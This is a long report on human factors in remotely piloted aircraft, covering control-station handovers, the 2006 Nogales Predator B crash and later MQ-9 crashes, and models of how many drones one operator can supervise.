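The share of losses involving human factors also varied greatly between kinds of aircraft. Published estimates range from 21 to 68 per cent. Kevin Williams, who reviewed military accidents for the FAA in 2004, concluded that electrical and mechanical faults contributed more than human factors. At 21 per cent, the same calculation gives the opposite result, because preventing every loss that involved human factors would leave about 3.2 losses per 100,000 hours, whereas preventing the rest would leave 0.8.

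Later civil data give the claim less support. Most occurrences with remotely piloted aircraft from 2006 to 2015 involved a component failure, and analysts concluded that regulators should attend to airworthiness before pilot licensing. More recent research also found that mechanical and equipment problems were the leading cause. In a separate count, loss of control in flight was the largest category, with 36 per cent of accidents. This category includes aircraft that stop responding to commands or move without one, but it does not specify why control was lost.

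Figures published by DroneLife suggest the opposite. By 2025, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had processed nearly 700 reports about unmanned aircraft, at about 18 a month, and commercial drone operators mentioned human factors in most of theirs. But these reports are voluntary, and operators can describe their own workload more easily than they can diagnose a faulty part. People's reports of near misses will therefore probably identify human factors more often than examinations of wreckage do.

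The newer counts cover different aircraft from the military review, including many small civil drones, so they do not refute it. But they show that its figure of 60.2 per cent does not hold for all unmanned aviation. In 2024, Kaliardos and colleagues still cited the 2006 review and Williams's report to support their statement about the importance of human factors in accidents, though both deal with aircraft from more than twenty years ago.

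Accident counts also leave out the accidents that people prevented. Kaliardos and colleagues point out that airline pilots deal with malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights, more than 157,000 times as often as human error is implicated in an accident. Few of those malfunctions would have led to a crash if the pilot had done nothing, so the ratio overstates how often pilots prevent accidents. Still, an investigator who counts only failures will overestimate what an operator gains by removing people.

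### The case for technology as the main limit

Pilots of conventional aircraft must watch for other aircraft and avoid them. An unmanned aircraft in shared airspace has nobody on board to look out, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other traffic and helps the pilot, or the aircraft itself, keep clear. Training cannot make up for a missing sensor, and small aircraft have little room for equipment. According to Kaliardos and colleagues, radar is also especially prone to false tracks at low altitude. Fitting every drone with a transponder would create another problem because, as Cardosi noted, air traffic controllers' screens could not handle that many signals.

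Time pressure strengthens the case for automatic avoidance. Under the standard Hobbs describes, two aircraft are "well clear" if they do not come within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with a time limit of roughly 35 seconds before their closest approach. A one-second satellite delay takes up only about 3 per cent of that time, but two aircraft 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 metres per second have only about six seconds left. In that time a remote pilot would have to receive the warning, understand it and send a command, and the link might fail.

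In the session on ground-control automation, Marcie Langelier of the US Navy described the Navy's plan to equip its Triton surveillance aircraft with ACAS Xu. This collision-avoidance system acts from on board without waiting for the pilot, because aircraft can converge too fast for the delays involved. Better autonomy removes the human task here, so the crew doesn't have to react quickly. It only has to learn promptly what the aircraft did and how far it has left its route.

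Certification, in which a manufacturer proves to a regulator that a design is safe, is another obstacle. John Hansman, a member of the workshop's steering committee, said that the autonomous systems at the time were glorified autopilots and that future ones would be much harder to certify. Rob Hughes of the manufacturer Northrop Grumman suggested certifying the operator, link and automation together as one system, but said that the required level of safety was an open question. Rules on where unmanned aircraft may fly, and on how many one pilot may control, can prevent a flight even when the crew is well trained and the control station is good.

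Kaliardos doubted that automation would eventually take over everything and leave no operator to integrate, even if it could take over collision avoidance. He told the workshop that full automation was probably not feasible in the foreseeable future, because designers lack the experience to automate responses to circumstances that nobody can anticipate. Hughes also questioned the assumption that more autonomy means more safety, and asked how well automation would withstand deliberate disruption.

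Kaliardos's doubt is an expert judgement from 2018, not a measured limit, although he, Holbrook and Hobbs still expected people to be needed in their 2024 paper. His doubt also leaves room for much automation. Langelier's example shows that automation can take over one dangerous task while the crew keeps the rest. Progress one task at a time weakens the claim about integration, even if no aircraft can cope with everything.

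### Can technology and integration be separated?

One way to classify a limit is by what would remove it. When the pilot shut down the engine while lowering the landing gear, everything on the aircraft was working. Moving the switch or putting a guard over it would have prevented the error with existing parts, so this was clearly a failure of integration.

An engine that stops because an uncertified part breaks is also clearly a technology failure. A well-trained crew may choose a better place to crash, which is why NASA identified more than 280 emergency landing sites for Ikhana's flights over wildfires. But only a better part or a second engine would have kept the aircraft flying, whatever the crew's displays, rota or training.

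Many other cases involve both technology and integration. The stuck throttle was a mechanical fault, but the control station delayed its discovery. Kaliardos and colleagues report that human actions are among the most common causes of link problems. A crew can lose the link by flying the aircraft out of range or behind a hill, selecting the wrong frequency, or pulling out a cable. Hobbs also mentions screen locks that shut the pilot out. Classifying every lost link as a technology problem therefore understates the role of integration.

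Detect-and-avoid systems depend on sensors, but engineers also had to run simulations with people at the controls to find out how much warning a remote pilot needs. In trials by Rorie and colleagues, which Hobbs cites, pilots acted sooner and strayed too close to other aircraft less often when displays suggested a range of manoeuvres than when they only showed the traffic. Part of the gain that a user might credit to the new equipment therefore came from how well it suited the pilot.

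The breadth of human-system integration makes the comparison even harder. Supporters of the claim can describe almost any failure as poor integration, including the decision to buy an aircraft without a backup engine. A claim that broad could hardly be false, and it would not help anyone decide whether to spend the next million on a sensor or a simulator.

Whether human-system integration limits unmanned aviation more than technology does depends on which limit is considered and what would remove it. The claim is persuasive for accidents caused by the early military control stations, because known and fairly inexpensive changes to displays, controls and training would have prevented many of them. It is much weaker for routine flight among other aircraft, since even an excellent crew cannot avoid traffic that the aircraft's sensors do not detect.

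## What goes wrong when an aircraft passes to another operator or control station?

A Predator B, the surveillance aircraft that US Customs and Border Protection flies along the Mexican border, can stay in the air for more than 30 hours. Its crews may hand it over several times in one flight, and Hobbs notes that the risk of an error or misunderstanding accumulates with each handover. Many of the recorded accidents and incidents involve a lever or setting at the receiving end that did not match what the aircraft was doing, a mismatch that took effect as soon as control was transferred.

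### The steps of a handover

A handover starts with a briefing. The receiving crew needs to know where the aircraft is, what is wrong with it, and what it will do if it loses its link. A handover can also reveal previous mistakes, as when the relief crew mentioned earlier noticed an outdated lost-link procedure.

The receiving crew then matches its controls to those of the station in command. Under the checklist for switching between two Predator B consoles, the pilot confirms that the stabilisation system and ignition are on, sets three levers to the same positions as on the other console, and compares the autopilot modes. A pilot should be sitting at each console, ready to switch back.

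The radio link then switches to the new station, which Hobbs says can happen in three ways. In a seamless transfer, command passes instantly. In a "make before you break" transfer, both stations can command the aircraft for a while, so the crews must avoid sending commands at the same time. In a "break before you make" transfer, the old station stops transmitting before the new one starts, so for several seconds or longer nobody can command the aircraft or talk to air traffic control through its radio. Some systems work this way, but the FAA said in 2013 that it would not accept the method for future flights in civil airspace.

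Finally, the crews confirm which of them has control and that the aircraft is responding properly. The likely mistakes depend on what was transferred.

| Handover | What changes | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Between shifts at one console | The pilot | The new pilot does not learn of a fault or an outdated plan |
| Between consoles in one station | The controls | The levers on the new console are in different positions |
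| Between stations | The pilot, the controls and usually the link | The new station has the wrong settings, or takes control too early |
| From autopilot to pilot | What sets the engine power and flight path | The pilot's levers do not match what the autopilot was doing |

A handover from the autopilot can be the most abrupt, because there may be no briefing and no second crew to take the aircraft back.

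### The crash near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed in the Arizona desert near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Brief of Accident* (2007) traces the crash to transferring control from one console to another in the same control station.

The consoles were almost identical. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew the aircraft from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each had a condition lever, whose function depended on what the console was controlling. On the pilot's console, the forward position let fuel into the engine, the middle position cut it off, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the iris. Camera operators usually left it in the middle, which locked the iris.

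The pilot took over at 03:00 after a normal briefing. Soon afterwards, a screen on the pilot's console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. The pilot decided to fly from the camera console, and the agent left the station. The pilot checked the ignition and the stabilisation system but was in a hurry, did not use the checklist, and left the condition lever in the middle position. As a result, switching consoles cut off the engine's fuel.

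| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 03:32:58 | The data show the condition lever in the "stop" position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine failure warning appears |
| 03:35:03 | The station loses all data and video from the aircraft |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The warning appeared within four seconds, but the pilot noticed only that the aircraft was losing height. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to Customs and Border Protection, explains why the cause was hard to see. The camera console's main display did not normally show engine data, because camera operators did not need it. A lower display listed the engine warning among several others without ranking them by urgency. The alarm used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed.

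The pilot and the technician mistakenly concluded that the second console had frozen too. They switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure and climb. With its engine stopped, the aircraft could only glide, and it soon sank out of the antenna's line of sight. It had already shut down the satellite link to save its battery, and the automatic restart system needed that link. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine after a quick diagnosis.

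The aircraft had also shut down its transponder, so air traffic controllers lost its position and altitude. The pilot told them that the link had failed but not that the aircraft had left its reserved airspace, and nobody declared an emergency.

The NTSB listed the probable causes as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, whose presence was a condition of letting this pilot fly. It also blamed unresolved console lockups, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak oversight by Customs and Border Protection. A log listed 16 lockups in less than five months. Two had occurred just before this flight, and a technician had responded by swapping processor cards between the consoles, which may simply have moved the fault.

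The pilot had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours but the Predator B for only 27. The Predator A had no condition lever to match between consoles. The pilot had also missed five parts of the Predator B course, including handovers on the ground and in the air, and had no simulator to practise in.

The board issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to Customs and Border Protection. It wanted General Atomics to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and to rank warnings by urgency. It also asked for a way to restart the engine after a lost link, a transponder that keeps working without the engine, a fix for the lockups, better emergency training, and a backup pilot nearby. The other five went to the FAA. According to the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), one was to apply the established emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to unmanned ones.

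The mistake that led to the crash had happened before, although the emphasis on the checklist makes it look like one pilot's lapse. In July 2004, the crew of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft switched operating positions and cut off the fuel, which stopped the engine, but they managed to restart it. Two crews made the same mistake within two years, so the lever's design is at least as much to blame as the pilots.

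Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, call the mistake mode confusion, in which a system behaves unexpectedly because its user has overlooked its current state. They propose a warning and a lockout that would block the switch between consoles when their controls do not match. A similar change to the Predator B was proposed after the accident, but by October 2007 the NTSB had not received enough detail to judge it. A lockout would have prevented this shutdown, but it must still allow a pilot whose console has frozen to move to the other one.

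The condition lever was a problem again in June 2020, when an Air Force pilot confused it with the nearby flap lever and crashed an MQ-9. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Mixed Up MQ-9 Controls in June 2020 Crash* reports that no markings, colours or guards distinguished the two levers.

The Nogales crash gives qualified support to the claim about human-system integration. A technical fault began the sequence, and reliable consoles would have prevented it. But once the screen froze, a different lever, clearer warnings, more thorough training or a second pilot could each have saved the aircraft.

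### What remote pilots reported

Crash reports leave out handovers that nearly went wrong. To find some of these, Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (*Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, 2021) questioned 23 pilots in groups of two or three and collected 90 incidents. Seventeen involved aircraft under 400 pounds, 60 involved aircraft of 2,000 to 15,000 pounds, and the rest involved heavier aircraft. The pilots described trouble with handovers, links, controls and displays, automation modes, data entry, checklists and air traffic control.

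Hobbs and colleagues divide the handover problems into mismatched settings and unintended transfers. In one mismatch, a crew was checking a handover on the ground with the engine idling and the parking brake on. The receiving station had the brake off and the power at 80 per cent, so when control passed to it, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

*C2-Related Incidents Reported by UAS Pilots*, by Hobbs, Cardoza and Null, describes two unintended transfers of control. In one, a pilot was preparing to receive an aircraft and did not realise that the station's transmitters were on. When the pilot pointed the antenna at the aircraft to pick up its camera picture, the pilot also took control of it. In the other, the operator of a backup station skipped some checklist steps and set the station to transmit instead of receive. A small aircraft on its launcher went to full throttle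 while people were working around it.

A lost link can make a proper handover impossible. In one incident, the satellite link to a circling aircraft failed after the pilot had set the aircraft to tolerate a lost link for three hours. The relief pilot did not want to accept an aircraft when nobody knew where it was or what it was doing, but eventually took it. Another station with a direct radio link later took over. In a different incident, a station lost its links to all its aircraft when the power company cut a line. Its backup batteries lasted up to 18 minutes, which was not long enough for the generators to start.

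Even a brief interruption can trigger an aircraft's emergency procedure, as happened when one aircraft passed behind a mountain peak for about a second. The pilot had programmed the right procedure and said that the aircraft might otherwise have been lost.

These incidents show that some of the errors at Nogales were not unique to one crew or aircraft type. Hobbs and Null write in *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that more research is still needed on how best to conduct a handover and which design features would support it.

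### Later military accidents

A pilot can also receive control without asking for it. In August 2023, an MQ-9, the military designation of the Predator B, landed under manual control at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the crash that followed. The pilot moved the throttle to idle after touchdown, as usual, and three seconds later the station lost its link to the aircraft. The aircraft automatically went to full power and took off again. Six seconds after lift-off the link returned, and control returned immediately to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle. The engine lost power and the aircraft stalled within four seconds. The pilot pushed the throttle fully forward 11 seconds after the link returned, but also raised the nose steeply, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit the runway four seconds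 later.

The standard procedure for this was for the pilot to move the throttle to match the automatic setting, or to switch off the ground transmitter and leave the autopilot in charge. The crew had 15 seconds before the link returned. They saw the aircraft climbing away but did not realise the lost-link software was flying it. The board blamed both the lost link and the crew's failure to follow the procedure. The design also contributed to the danger because it returned control without first comparing the pilot's throttle setting with the power the engine needed.

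A crash in Africa in February 2024 involved the same mismatch without a lost link. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, the automatic take-off system had set the engine to full power, but the pilot had left the manual throttle at zero. The pilot switched the system off 21 seconds after take-off, and the engine power fell to match the throttle. A simulator test suggested that the pilot had 18 seconds to add power and save the aircraft, but the pilot began to add it after 22 seconds. The aircraft had briefly kept climbing, which hid the problem, and the sensor operator suspected a mechanical failure.

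Even when the levers match, the receiving station can turn their positions into the wrong commands. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash in November 2015 describes an MQ-9 whose generator had failed. Its crew handed it to the nearest station that could land it, but that station's controls were not calibrated for the MQ-9. The engine went into reverse thrust immediately after the handover, and the aircraft stalled and fell 8,000 feet in less than a minute. The first crew took it back by satellite, but its flight control units had failed during the fall, so they had to crash it in an unpopulated area.

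A crash in Nevada in December 2012 had a similar cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Doomed Reaper* reports that technicians had misconfigured the throttle, and the pilot who inspected the station before the flight missed the error by skipping part of the checklist. A different pilot flew the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force found that when that pilot turned off the autopilot's altitude hold, the throttle setting put the engine into reverse thrust.

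Following a checklist can take attention away from flying. In June 2016, a pilot taking over an MQ-9 mistook a programmed climb for a malfunction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Distracted by Checklist Caused MQ-9 Crash* reports that the pilot turned off the autopilot by switching to the landing configuration, which also disabled the stall protection. The aircraft stalled while the pilot was absorbed in the handover checklist. The pilot was an experienced instructor with 767 hours on the MQ-9, so the mistake is hard to attribute to inexperience. The U.S. Air Force board listed the pilot's decision to prioritize the checklist as one of the causes.

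A crew that receives an aircraft can also remove a possible way of handing it back. In May 2017, a crew that had just received an MQ-9 switched off the modem that connected it to the previous station. The U.S. Air Force found that about 20 minutes after the handover, another MQ-9 transmitting on the ground blocked the signal from the aircraft on its final approach, and the aircraft crashed.

These cases are all crashes, so without a count of the handovers that went smoothly, they cannot show how risky an average handover is. But mismatched controls were still destroying aircraft almost 18 years after Nogales, even though crews had procedures to prevent the mismatch.

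### When may a pilot cancel an automatic manoeuvre?

Under the Navy's plan, the Triton's collision-avoidance system would take control from the pilot for a few seconds and then return it, which is a harder kind of handover. In the National Academies session on ground-control automation, Langelier said that designers had to decide when a pilot or ground controller could override the system's decisions, how the override would work, and how control would return to the automation once normal flight resumed. The display might grey out some information during the manoeuvre.

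A remote pilot may need to override the system because it might react to a false radar track or turn the aircraft towards a danger that its sensors do not detect. But the pilot sees the situation late, and the command to cancel takes more time to arrive. If the satellite delay totals one second and two aircraft are closing at 200 metres per second, they will be 200 metres closer before the pilot's decision takes effect, not counting the time needed to decide. A cancellation that was sensible when the pilot looked at the screen could therefore turn the aircraft back towards the other one.

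Banning overrides would prevent that mistake, but the pilot could not correct the system when it is wrong. A compromise might let the pilot cancel the manoeuvre only before it starts, or only after the other aircraft has passed.

Returning control to the automation carries a risk like the one at Kanoya. If the autopilot resumes its previous heading, it may steer the aircraft back into the conflict. The crew needs to know which heading and altitude the autopilot will resume before they re-engage it. Langelier presented these matters as still under study in 2018.

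### A misplaced lever and an outdated internal model

A familiar action can have an unexpected result for both drivers and remote pilots. When the pilot at Nogales switched consoles, the engine stopped. A driver with an outdated internal model turns the wheel by the usual amount and the car swings too far.

A checklist can prevent the pilot's problem because anyone can see where a lever is and move it before the handover. Nobody can inspect a driver's internal model this way, and reading an instruction cannot correct it. The Stanford drivers knew the steering would become very sensitive but still needed several lane changes to adapt.

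The badly calibrated throttles of 2012 and 2015 fall between these two cases. The lever worked, but moving it had a different effect from the one the pilot expected, much as turning the wheel did in the Stanford car. A checklist could still have helped, because the crew could have recalibrated the station to restore the normal response. A driver who takes over at motorway speed has no such way to make an ordinary car respond as it did in town.

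In an ordinary car, the accelerator is the closest equivalent of a mismatched throttle. If the automation has been holding speed and the driver takes over without pressing the pedal, the car slows down. This may partly explain why the drivers in Madigan and colleagues' study drove at uneven speeds.

Hobbs's review of the human factors of remote flying reports no test of motor adaptation in remote pilots, and these accidents can all be explained without it. One pilot in the incident study reached to lower the landing gear and turned off the stabilisation system instead. The pilot blamed "muscle memory", but pressing a well-practised button by mistake is a slip of habit rather than a wrong prediction about how the aircraft will respond. The steep pull on the controls at Kanoya could just as easily have come from alarm, with the ground only seconds away.

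Motor adaptation probably matters less to most remote pilots than to drivers, because selecting a heading from a menu doesn't require precise movement. A long delay might weaken adaptation further, as delayed feedback did in Wang and colleagues' reaching experiment. Pilots who land by hand over a fast local link are most likely to be affected. Researchers could test these pilots in a simulator by changing the stick's sensitivity between landings and looking for an aftereffect.

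## How many vehicles can one person supervise and rescue?

At Nogales, a pilot and a technician were supervising one aircraft, and both misread its stopped engine. Companies that deliver parcels by drone or run driverless taxis want one person to supervise many vehicles at once. The vehicles need no help most of the time, so the number one person can handle depends on how often they need it, how long each rescue takes, and how many need help at the same time.

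### Fan-out and waiting time

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise adequately. The simplest formula for it, first proposed for ground robots, uses two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to restore performance to that level.

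Suppose someone attends to one vehicle and then leaves it alone. During its neglect time they can attend to NT/IT other vehicles, and adding the original vehicle gives

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each vehicle can be neglected for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can supervise seven vehicles. After attending to the first, the person can attend to the other six in the 120 seconds before the first needs attention again.

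With seven vehicles, the person in the example is busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The person in the example would be busy 71 per cent of the time with five vehicles and 57 per cent with four, so a cautious employer would stop at four.

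The formula also assumes that every vehicle gets help the moment it needs it. In practice a vehicle may wait because the person is helping another one, or because the person has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays together as waiting time (WT) and put it in the denominator:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Their interaction time already includes the time a vehicle waits while the person works out what to do about it, so WT excludes it. In the example, a WT of 20 seconds reduces the fan-out from 7 to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

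Putting the waiting time there is a modelling choice. When a vehicle waits in a queue, the person is busy with another vehicle, so the formula counts the same seconds twice, as waiting time for one and interaction time for the other. Cummings and Mitchell justify this choice by arguing that a waiting vehicle is already performing below standard. They present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control. Queues are rare with two vehicles and common with ten, so a waiting time measured with one fleet may be wrong for a larger one.

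### Where the waiting came from

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervised four aircraft that flew their own routes. Participants had to change the plan when targets or threats changed and answer questions from a simulated commander. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

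The software gave participants different amounts of help. Three worked from a table of times and three from a coloured timeline. Another three had a timeline that also marked busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. For the last three, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

In the busier session, including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the type of help. The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, which Cummings and Mitchell had expected to remove most of the queues. The main cause was loss of situation awareness. For example, participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a danger zone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

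The software that suggested schedule changes worsened performance. Participants who had it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed their attention. Extra advice can therefore reduce the number of vehicles a person can handle if following it takes attention away from the vehicles.

The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Every participant had four aircraft, so the experiment did not test larger numbers. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission. Cummings and Mitchell inferred a loss of awareness whenever an aircraft needed help and the participant was doing nothing, but some of those participants may have been thinking. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is better supported than the 36 per cent figure.

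### When many vehicles call at once

Fan-out uses average times, which don't show how bad the worst moments are. Suppose one person supervises 20 vehicles, each needing 20 seconds of help about once an hour. The person is busy for 400 seconds an hour, or 11 per cent of the time. They could supervise about 180 vehicles according to the simple formula.

If all 20 vehicles request help at the same moment, the person can help only one immediately. The next waits 20 seconds, the one after that 40, and the last 19 × 20 = 380 seconds, more than six minutes. Adding staff shortens the queue but leaves each person with even less to do in a normal hour.

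| People available | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 s | 380 s |
| 2 | 90 s | 180 s |
| 4 | 40 s | 80 s |
| 10 | 10 s | 20 s |

The order in which the person answers matters as much as the total. If one of the 20 vehicles needs help within a minute and the person does not know which, they have a one in five chance of reaching it in time, because they can get to only four vehicles in that minute. A display that ranked the calls by urgency could get that vehicle help in time without shortening the average wait.

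When twenty vehicles all need help at once, the cause is almost always something that affects all of them, such as a storm, a closed airspace or a failed radio station, because independent problems would almost never coincide in all twenty. One control station mentioned earlier lost its links to all its aircraft when the power company cut a line. The number of vehicles one person can safely supervise therefore depends on what could affect them all at once and on how long each can safely wait for help, and the fan-out formula includes neither.

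### A model of one supervisor with 100 delivery drones

The FAA paid for a study of these limits by ASSURE, a group of universities that researches unmanned aircraft. At the time, US rules for small drones prohibited one person from operating several at once, and the FAA wanted evidence on whether and how to relax the rules. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) combines a review of about 100 papers, an analysis of the mistakes a supervisor might make, and a computer model of the supervisor's workload.

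Most of the studies in the review were simulator experiments with two to 20 vehicles. None was a field study of aircraft flying the kind of mission operators now have in mind. Many experimenters asked participants how hard they had worked, but few measured collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations.

ASSURE then modelled a control-room supervisor watching up to 100 identical drones as they deliver parcels. Each drone flies independently for up to 20 minutes. The model covers only the flight to the customer and back, not take-off, landing or the delivery. The software, which the US Army developed, represents a person as a network of small tasks, each with a duration and a workload score. It normally adds the same workload for every extra aircraft. The researchers thought this unrealistic for someone scanning a screen, so they used a logarithmic function instead, in which each extra drone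 adds less workload than the one before.

The researchers ran 8,875 simulated shifts in which nothing went wrong. The number of drones, and the number launched at once, affected workload most. The lengths of shifts and breaks made no significant difference, and most of the significant effects were small. Large fleets look manageable in this model partly because it assumes that workload rises logarithmically with the number of drones, so going from 50 drones to 100 adds no more workload than going from 25 to 50. The researchers had no measurements from real fleets to check this against.

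Another 11,700 runs included a lost link, a mid-air collision or an emergency in the airspace. Workload hardly rose when the supervisor passed the affected drone to a specialist who dealt only with unexpected events. It rose more when the supervisor had to deal with a lost link or a collision personally. The airspace emergency reduced workload because the supervisor grounded some of the drones and had fewer to watch.

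That last result shows why workload is a poor measure of safety. Landing a group of drones in a hurry is probably the most dangerous part of the shift, yet it lowers the workload score. Distraction lowers it too, because the researchers represented a wandering mind partly as a 10 per cent drop in workload. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention therefore appears to be coping better.

Handing every difficult case to a specialist keeps the ordinary supervisor's workload low, but ASSURE did not model the specialist's workload or the handovers between the two, which is an even bigger gap. It also left out the situations in which a queue would form, such as simultaneous events and cascades, where one problem causes another.

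ASSURE had planned to test people in a simulator, but dropped the tests in September 2021 to do more modelling, partly because no suitable system was available. The study therefore identifies what experimenters should test, but does not establish that one person can safely supervise 100 drones. ASSURE writes that experiments with trained people and real aircraft must verify the results.

### The case for much larger fleets

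Delivery drones are the best argument that one person could supervise far more than the four aircraft in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. They fly short, similar, independent trips and seldom need a human decision. A drone that cannot continue may be able to hover or land. Flights of 20 minutes also make shift changes easier. In ASSURE's model, the supervisor stops accepting flights that would not finish before the break, so nobody has to hand over a drone in the air the way Predator crews do several times in one flight.

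Industry specialists told ASSURE they expected each drone to have an unexpected event about once a week and to resolve most of these without help. That would be about 14 events a day for 100 drones, and about 700 for a company with 5,000. If one in ten of those 700 needed ten minutes of a specialist's time, the work would take about 12 hours a day, which two people on successive shifts could handle.

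These calculations rest on a forecast by people whose companies would benefit from larger fleets. ASSURE notes in the same study that no data exist on how often unscheduled events happen in practice. The calculations also assume that these events are spread evenly over the day. If a sudden storm affected 60 drones and each needed ten minutes, a single specialist would reach the last one after almost ten hours, long after its battery had run out. Large fleets are therefore plausible only if the drones can handle, without human help, the conditions that affect many of them at once.

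Swarms, in which vehicles coordinate with one another, could raise the number further. The fan-out formula treats vehicles as independent, so each needs its own 20 seconds. If one instruction could direct ten vehicles, the person in the earlier example could handle seven groups, or 70 vehicles, with the same effort, but a wrong instruction would misdirect all ten vehicles in a group.

How much a swarm helps depends on who coordinates it. ASSURE also modelled a team of up to 11 drones that start planned fires along a ridge and monitor their spread. The supervisor had to talk to colleagues, adjust how often the drones dropped fire-starting spheres, and check the areas under surveillance. The modelled supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones, though the researchers suspect from their field experience that this is too pessimistic. Even so, a team that needs a person to coordinate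 it could be harder to supervise than a much larger fleet of independent drones.

### Approving plans too late

A person who supervises many aircraft usually approves or rejects plans made by software and seldom steers. In *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined how this arrangement could fail. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions between people, software and machines, including those that occur when nothing has broken.

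The method has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, damaged aircraft or a failed mission, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to them. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous command could come about.

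Johnson and colleagues found 130 such scenarios, from which they drew 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for designers to answer. Three of the published scenarios concern an operator who approves a plan too late:

- A decision that was not urgent becomes urgent because the situation has changed, but the system doesn't tell the operator.
- The software revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one version before the next arrives.
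- The operator approves a sound plan, but by the time the aircraft carry it out, conditions have changed and it no longer suits them.

An operator with only one aircraft could make each of these mistakes, but more aircraft make them more likely. Each plan waits longer while the operator checks the others, and the software has more reasons to revise it. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) report in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that an experiment by Cummings and colleagues showed that rapid replanning can overload operators and make the whole system perform worse.

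Johnson and colleagues recommend alerting the operator when a decision becomes urgent, and designing the system so that repeated changes to the plan never prevent the operator from responding. Because plans can go out of date, they also ask who should check that a command is still appropriate just before the aircraft carry it out. The aircraft or the planning software is probably better placed to do this than an operator who has moved on to another decision.

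The analysis gives no probabilities, so the 130 scenarios do not show how dangerous such a system would be or which scenario deserves the most money. It also does not set a maximum number of aircraft. But it does reveal failures that a workload model would miss, because an operator can approve an outdated plan without feeling any pressure. Johnson and colleagues similarly criticize simulator studies because they can reveal only the problems that the experimenters thought to include.

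### From counting vehicles to sharing out tasks

Published limits vary widely, so a single number means little without a description of the operator's work. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft. Porat and colleagues explain much of this spread by distinguishing three layers of control. The innermost keeps the aircraft stable, the next steers it along a route, and the outermost manages the mission and the camera. An operator who has to keep one aircraft stable has little attention left for a second.

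Porat and colleagues began by asking how many aircraft one person could supervise, which meant checking that each was working properly. They tested five experienced military operators in a simulated control room. At first the operators compared 13 readings for each aircraft with a paper list, which took about five minutes per aircraft. At that rate, checking five aircraft would take 25 minutes, and a fault could go unnoticed for most of that time.

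The researchers then improved the displays, for instance with orange and red fault warnings, and automated part of the checking. They concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 aircraft efficiently. When the operators also had to manage the missions and cameras, the limit was three.

Porat and colleagues next compared one operator with a team in charge of the same number of vehicles. The teams generally did better, but a single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the observed areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating. Because of these results, the researchers stopped looking for the highest number of vehicles per person and began studying how a group should divide its missions and vehicles.

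Peter Hancock and colleagues, whom Porat and colleagues cite, had already questioned the search for a higher number of aircraft per operator. They thought that having one person control many aircraft showed what design can do, not what it should do. John Senders, an engineer who commented on their work, argued that the ratio of aircraft to operators becomes irrelevant if one treats the whole team as a flexible system.

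Employers still need the ratio to decide how many people to hire. The better reason to study tasks is that doing so shows what determines the ratio. If managing cameras limits each person to three aircraft, a company could assign the cameras to one person and the health checks to another. But dividing the work creates new handovers. Porat and colleagues warn that people become disoriented when they switch between aircraft, video pictures or responsibilities, and respond more slowly and less accurately. Dividing the work helps only if the gains exceed these losses.

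Many civil operators work alone. Ley and Carnaroli (2026), in *How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations*, note that this was true of 58 per cent of the people who sent reports about unmanned aircraft to NASA's safety reporting system. A lone operator can't pass a difficult aircraft to a colleague and concentrate on the rest.

### Rules for flying out of sight

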